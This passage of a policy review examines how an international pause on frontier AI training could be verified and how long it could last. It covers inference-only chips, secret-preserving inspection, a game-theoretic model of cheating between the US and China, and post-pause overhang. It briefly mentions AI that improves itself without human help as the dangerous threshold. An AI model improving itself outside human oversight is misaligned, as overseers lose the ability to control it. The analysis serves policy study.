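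Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. The most important evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from defectors, which supports this view. Governments could start using these methods immediately, whereas automatic checks on what chips are running still need a lot of development.

The paper nevertheless names secret data centres as the hardest problem, and automating AI research will make it harder. Most of this research still needs both experts and chips. Once AI can do it alone, a secret project will need chips and a capable model but hardly any experts, which also leaves fewer people who might report it.

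Some of the measures, such as monitoring researchers' computers, would increase the risk that governments would abuse the draft treaty. Whistleblower schemes carry much less of this risk.

### The "hardwired pause"

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposes building much of the limit into the chips. Their "hardwired pause" on training new frontier models might last ten years. Two of the authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus. Governments would take three steps:

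- Stop the production of chips that can train new frontier models.
- Allow the production of inference-only chips, which could be designed to run only approved models.
- Retire the old chips as the new ones become available.

An inference-only chip restricts some operations that training requires. One way to make one is to build a finished model permanently into its circuits. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an existing example, the HC1, made by the Toronto company Taalas. The HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200.

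A chip tied to one model is a poor investment when better models keep appearing. In an article for Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen point out that a pause would remove this drawback. But leading models are much bigger than the HC1's. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would fill more than 80 chips of the HC1's capacity. The HC1 also accepts small add-ons that adjust the model, so regulators would have to decide how much adjustment to allow.

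The argument that a limit on AI can be enforced rests largely on the scale of the hardware needed for training. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, at a site in Texas larger than Central Park. To go far beyond Astra, a developer would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince inspectors throughout that the chips were doing something else. According to Fithian, all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

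This is a strong argument for a pause at today's frontier. A hidden site with 10,000 similar chips would need 40 to 60 months to repeat Astra's training, and would end up with a model OpenAI had built years earlier. The argument is much weaker for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site with 10,000 H100s could reach in three days. A lower limit leaves a larger margin of safety but is much harder to verify.

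The plan also relies on the chip supply chain being concentrated. Shipping one of ASML's machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. China has come closest to building a complete supply chain of its own, but still needs foreign components.

A hardwired pause would also avoid the build-up of chips that shortens the breakout time under Plan A, because the number of training-capable chips would fall as old ones were retired. A country that left the pause after several years would have to make new training-capable chips before it could train on a large scale.

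The transition to new chips is the plan's biggest technical weakness. Designing and producing them will take time, and meanwhile inspectors would still have to find the old chips and check what they were running. The plan would therefore depend on immature workload checks during its first years. Fithian thinks governments could find most old chips because a business that buys $10 million worth of computers will report the purchase to reduce its taxes. This is a good way to find ordinary owners, but a government with a secret project would have no tax reason to report its chips.

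The article in Mint acknowledges that inspectors may never detect someone training a small model on a single computer. This matters little while frontier models need 100,000 chips, but matters more as training methods improve. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after two years the hidden 10,000-chip site could produce a model as good as Astra in four to seven months. The article accepts that the length of a pause depends partly on how fast efficiency improves. Its proposal would also allow internationally run "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips openly, and some of that research might make training more efficient.

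Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political will. The working paper considers only the case where the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing too. The article adds that leaders may lose patience, and that the companies behind the approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulate them.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

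Even if inspectors had all the tools they needed, a country might refuse to admit them for fear of exposing its weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. If proving compliance requires more access than a country can safely give, no deal is possible, even when both sides would be better off with fewer weapons.

War on the Rocks applies this argument to an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. To confirm that a run stayed within its declared size, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could show how quickly the inspected country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military or intelligence work. They might even reveal how a leading developer trains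 its models, which is among its most valuable secrets.

Supporters of verification reply that technology can prove compliance without revealing secrets. Special hardware in a data centre could produce a cryptographic record showing that a training run stayed under the limit, without disclosing the model or its data. An AI reviewer could report suspected violations and keep the rest of the code private. War on the Rocks calls the necessary property "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can confirm what the inspectors collected and kept, instead of trusting them to ignore everything else.

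No one yet knows whether this would work between rival governments. Even a series of very brief reports could reveal how often a developer runs experiments. A rival could also store the reports and learn more from them later, with better AI. Improvements in AI analysis would therefore help inspectors but could also make countries more reluctant to admit them. China might also reasonably suspect that a security processor was collecting more than it should, because many of the leading AI chips are American designs.

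Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Governments could therefore verify some limits soon, but only through visits that reveal a lot. Judging by Coe and Vaynman's argument, countries would probably be especially unwilling to accept such visits.

The conflict is serious but does not rule out an agreement. The nuclear test protocols of 1990 and the Chemical Weapons Convention both let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites but limited them to narrow questions, such as how large an explosion was or whether a plant was making a forbidden chemical.

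Inference-only chips could also narrow what inspectors have to check for AI. Inspectors could examine the chip's design and test samples at the factory, and would then need to know much less about what each data centre was doing. During the transition, however, they would still need extensive access to the old chips, at a time when the two governments had little experience of inspecting each other's data centres.

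## How long a limit on AI could last

Chips that accumulate during a pause like Plan A's would shorten the breakout time. In November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model of when this would cause an agreement to fail.

### A secret advance gets faster

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop developing AI when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that a country needs four times as much research compute to double its pace of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year.

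The follower normally advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it helps less as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops, and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*, the follower catches up in

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here *G* is the gap when the leader stops, and *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If copying supplied four-fifths of the follower's progress when the leader stopped, the follower would take about 12 months to catch up, twice as long as one would expect from the lead.

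In an agreed pause, both countries stop, so the gap between them stays the same. But the longer the follower waits before secretly resuming work, the more compute it has. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.74 months after two.

### What each country would pay for monitoring

Gan gives each country a score for each outcome.

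| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| It cheats, and the other country does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other advances | 0.6 |

The scores combine the value of surviving (1), the value of controlling advanced AI (4), the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development. If both countries pause, for example, each expects half the value of control (2), a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a cost of 0.2, so its score is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

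Suppose inspectors uncover cheating at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and a cheat needs *w* months to succeed. Its chance of escaping detection is e^(−mw). If inspectors catch it, the other country restarts and both race. Cheating does not pay if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which simplifies to

mw ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383

The 2.2 is what a successful cheat gains compared with racing, and the 1.5 is what a country gains from a mutual pause. Monitoring costs each country 27*m* on the same scale, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains. They can therefore afford at most 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or about one every 18 months. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the cheat needs at least

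0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The agreement can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. The time the trailing country needs to catch up falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Score for pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
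| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24, pausing scores below the 1.0 that each country would get from racing. Monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would want to pay for it.

Most governments would probably not accept this little monitoring. At the start of the pause, inspectors would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating a bad bet on Gan's scores, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To cut that to 10 per cent, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the countries can sustain.

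### What would change the date

| Change to the model | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A response takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60 per cent of control in a race | 2.9 |
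| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

Matched safety research helps the agreement last by making the pause safer. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third, and applies that cut to the 10 per cent risk used in the scores. This raises the score for a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The agreement can then last until the follower's catch-up time falls to 5.44 months.

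Halving the price of monitoring lowers the critical time to 3.45 months. In this case the model stops at month 31.8, because a cheat who started later could not catch up before the pause is due to end at month 36. Cheaper monitoring therefore does more than matched safety research, which is a good reason to develop the workload checks that exist only as prototypes today.

Under the proposed "hardwired pause", the time the follower needs to catch up would stop falling. Plan A's five-year pause would need either much cheaper monitoring or some other deterrent, such as the plan's threat to destroy the new chips.

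### How far to trust the model

The finding that the response window shrinks as compute grows is more reliable than the specific date, month 18.9. The date depends strongly on the values given to survival and control, and Gan says no evidence guides the choice of those values.

Gan also ran the model with the much higher risks of the scenario it is based on, where a race causes a catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At first, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower from cheating. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race causes a catastrophe 28 per cent of the time, a pause has so little benefit that the agreement fails almost immediately.

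The model also leaves out the security cost of transparency, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. The cost of monitoring covers resources but not the military or commercial secrets that inspectors might learn. If exposure cost each country 0.5 on Gan's scale, a third of its gain from pausing, the critical time would rise to

0.383 × 27 ÷ (1.5 − 0.5) = 10.3 months

The follower's catch-up time falls below that level shortly before month 6. If exposure cost 1.5 or more, no agreement would be possible.

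On the other hand, the model may exaggerate the temptation to cheat. If the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen level. It then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. This follower therefore has much reason to cheat only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it can use the lead to attack its rival's computers.

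A more evenly matched rival is a bigger danger. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even without copying. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### Setting the ceiling by breakout time

Gan takes the level of the pause as given and asks how long it can last. A proposal from September 2026 instead starts with the breakout time that governments want and sets the ceiling low enough to provide it, as the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal did.

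The proposal sets a target of at least two to three years for breakout time, which is the time needed to get from the limit to a dangerous level of AI. AI reaches that level when it can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. Each advance in AI speeds up the next, so the last fifth of the way to that level would take less time than the fifth before it. A model can therefore be harmless and still leave too little time to stop someone from building its successor. The target includes a wide margin for error because a breakout time that experts estimate at three years might actually be one year.

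Governments could lengthen the breakout time by allowing only weaker models or fewer chips. They would also keep adjusting the ceiling. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge might order developers to delete their best permitted model and fall back to the previous one. If someone released a model above the ceiling, the authority would reduce the number of chips anyone could own.

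Breakout time is a better basis for a ceiling than a fixed amount of training compute, because it is what matters for enforcement. But nobody can calculate it for AI as analysts could for Iran. The proposal's author guesses that self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, and would therefore delete some of the best models of September 2026, including GPT-6.

Deletion would help only up to a point, because anyone can still download the best open models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind the leading ones. Going back to that level would therefore give a breakout time of roughly one and a half to two and a half years at the current pace. To reach three years, governments would also have to cut the number of chips.

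The deletion would also be very hard to verify. Barnett points out that developers copy a model onto many chips during training, and that the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Inspectors did not have this problem when Iran shipped its uranium stock to Russia.

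### Options that governments could lose

Governments can also lose the means of enforcing a ceiling if they delay. Barnett's *The Closing Window* sorts developments that would make restraint harder according to how easily governments could reverse them.

| How hard to reverse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods, new kinds of AI, the creation or release of a dangerous model |
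| Difficult | Chips in places that nobody tracks, training spread across small sites, an economy that depends on AI |
| Reversible | Tampering with monitoring devices, lobbying by AI companies, refusal to admit inspectors |

These developments also make one another worse. For example, a government that expects a ban may secretly stockpile chips, and the stockpile then makes better training methods more dangerous.

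Barnett warns that there may be no clear sign before the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to prepare now, even if they have not decided to stop anything. They could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and make developers report their models' abilities.

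This argument is persuasive for measures that are useful anyway, such as tracking chips to prevent smuggling. It is weaker as a reason to stop development immediately, because it includes no probabilities or dates, and an invisible threshold could be close or far away. Barnett also works at MIRI, which wants a halt. But the political obstacles that dominate the current debate are mostly reversible, while several of the technical changes are permanent. A government that waits for agreement with its rivals before it starts tracking chips may get that agreement too late to enforce it.

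### If only the leader stops

A country that stops advancing its AI alone gives its rivals time to catch up but less to copy. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American progress to draw on.

The second estimate comes mainly from the think tank IFP. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which IFP calculates should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation from American models cancels half of that lead, though this estimate is rough because evidence on distillation is scarce. ChinaTalk thinks followers benefit slightly more than IFP estimates, because they can also buy training data cheaply a few months later and use methods that American companies have already tested.

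AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan's figure of 12 months comes from this estimate, so it is not independent confirmation. Scher and colleagues allow only about six months. The difference between six months and twelve depends mostly on how much Chinese progress would slow once there was nothing new to copy.

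American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning to make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data lost to distillation by 90 to 99 per cent. But customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, which are valuable for training a rival. In Gan's model, the follower catches up in 12 months. Halving the rate of copying extends this to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends it to 13.3. Better security might therefore give the United States more time than tighter chip controls.

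ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without necessarily losing its lead. Limits on American compute would shrink the lead. If companies only delayed the release of new models, the lead might not shrink at all, because Chinese developers would also have to wait for new models to learn from. But release delays would not keep AI under a ceiling, since companies would continue building stronger models internally.

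The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when AI is more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. Gan finds that this can backfire if the other country keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leading country's AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. But it raises the chance of a catastrophe from either country's AI from 80 to 97 per cent, because the other country catches up just as AI reaches its most dangerous stage. A rule that makes the leading country use older models for its research, similar to the waiting period that Amodei wants, raises the combined risk to 87 per cent. These figures assume that the other country races throughout and learns about safety half as fast as the leading one.

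China might also choose to slow down, but it has less reason to. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies and officials think self-improving AI is still a long way off, partly because they have fewer chips. They worry more about political and social risks, and the companies are trying to close the gap. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who opposes a slowdown, said in September that China had "already rejected" one, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Trump and China's president have since discussed AI guardrails.

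A unilateral stop could give safety research and negotiations perhaps an extra six months to a year. It could not hold AI at a fixed level for longer unless China also stopped.

### What happens when a pause ends

If chips pile up during a pause, developers may use them all at once when it ends. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang. In Gan's model, the leader normally needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. After a three-year pause, it needs 3.6 months. By the same formula, it would need about one month after a five-year pause.

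In the model, safety research during a two-year pause can still cut the chance of a catastrophe from 80 per cent to 7 per cent. But this assumes that safety research keeps producing results while AI capability stays fixed, and that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other country's AI. Without the second assumption, the risk after the same pause is 79 per cent.

Other technologies provide little evidence of jumps in progress after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a search through several hundred graphs of technical progress for any that rose steadily, paused for an outside reason, and then quickly returned to the old trend. None fit this pattern completely.

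Among technologies whose progress was interrupted by a ban or a war, the land speed record came closest to returning to its earlier trend. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines, and records rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite return to the earlier trend, and another pause followed. Progress in optical cables did return to its old trend after a pause, but technical difficulties caused that pause, not a ban or a war.

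A commenter in an online discussion of the article suggests that the US Navy between the world wars may look somewhat similar, though the navies of the other great powers do not. But a navy's total size depends more on international tensions than on shipbuilding technology.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules. Investors and talented people move to other fields. If developers of the banned technology were major buyers of some component, its makers have less reason to improve it.

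These reasons apply only partly to AI. A ceiling that lets people keep using existing models would preserve much of the demand for chips, and Plan A predicts that this demand will grow enormously. One reader also objected that compute may be the main bottleneck in AI and could keep getting cheaper during a pause, whereas many other technologies need their own new research to advance. The lack of precedents is therefore a reason to doubt that every pause ends in a jump, but it is weak evidence about a pause during which companies keep building data centres.

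Developers can make up most of the time lost to a short delay. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Parekh 2026). It also promised to wait 14 days before using a powerful new model to improve the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the training with better methods.

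The waiting periods would have a larger effect because they slow the research itself. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, the range Amodei proposes for the law, would delay it by about two months. These estimates are uncertain and come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would allow without an agreement with China.
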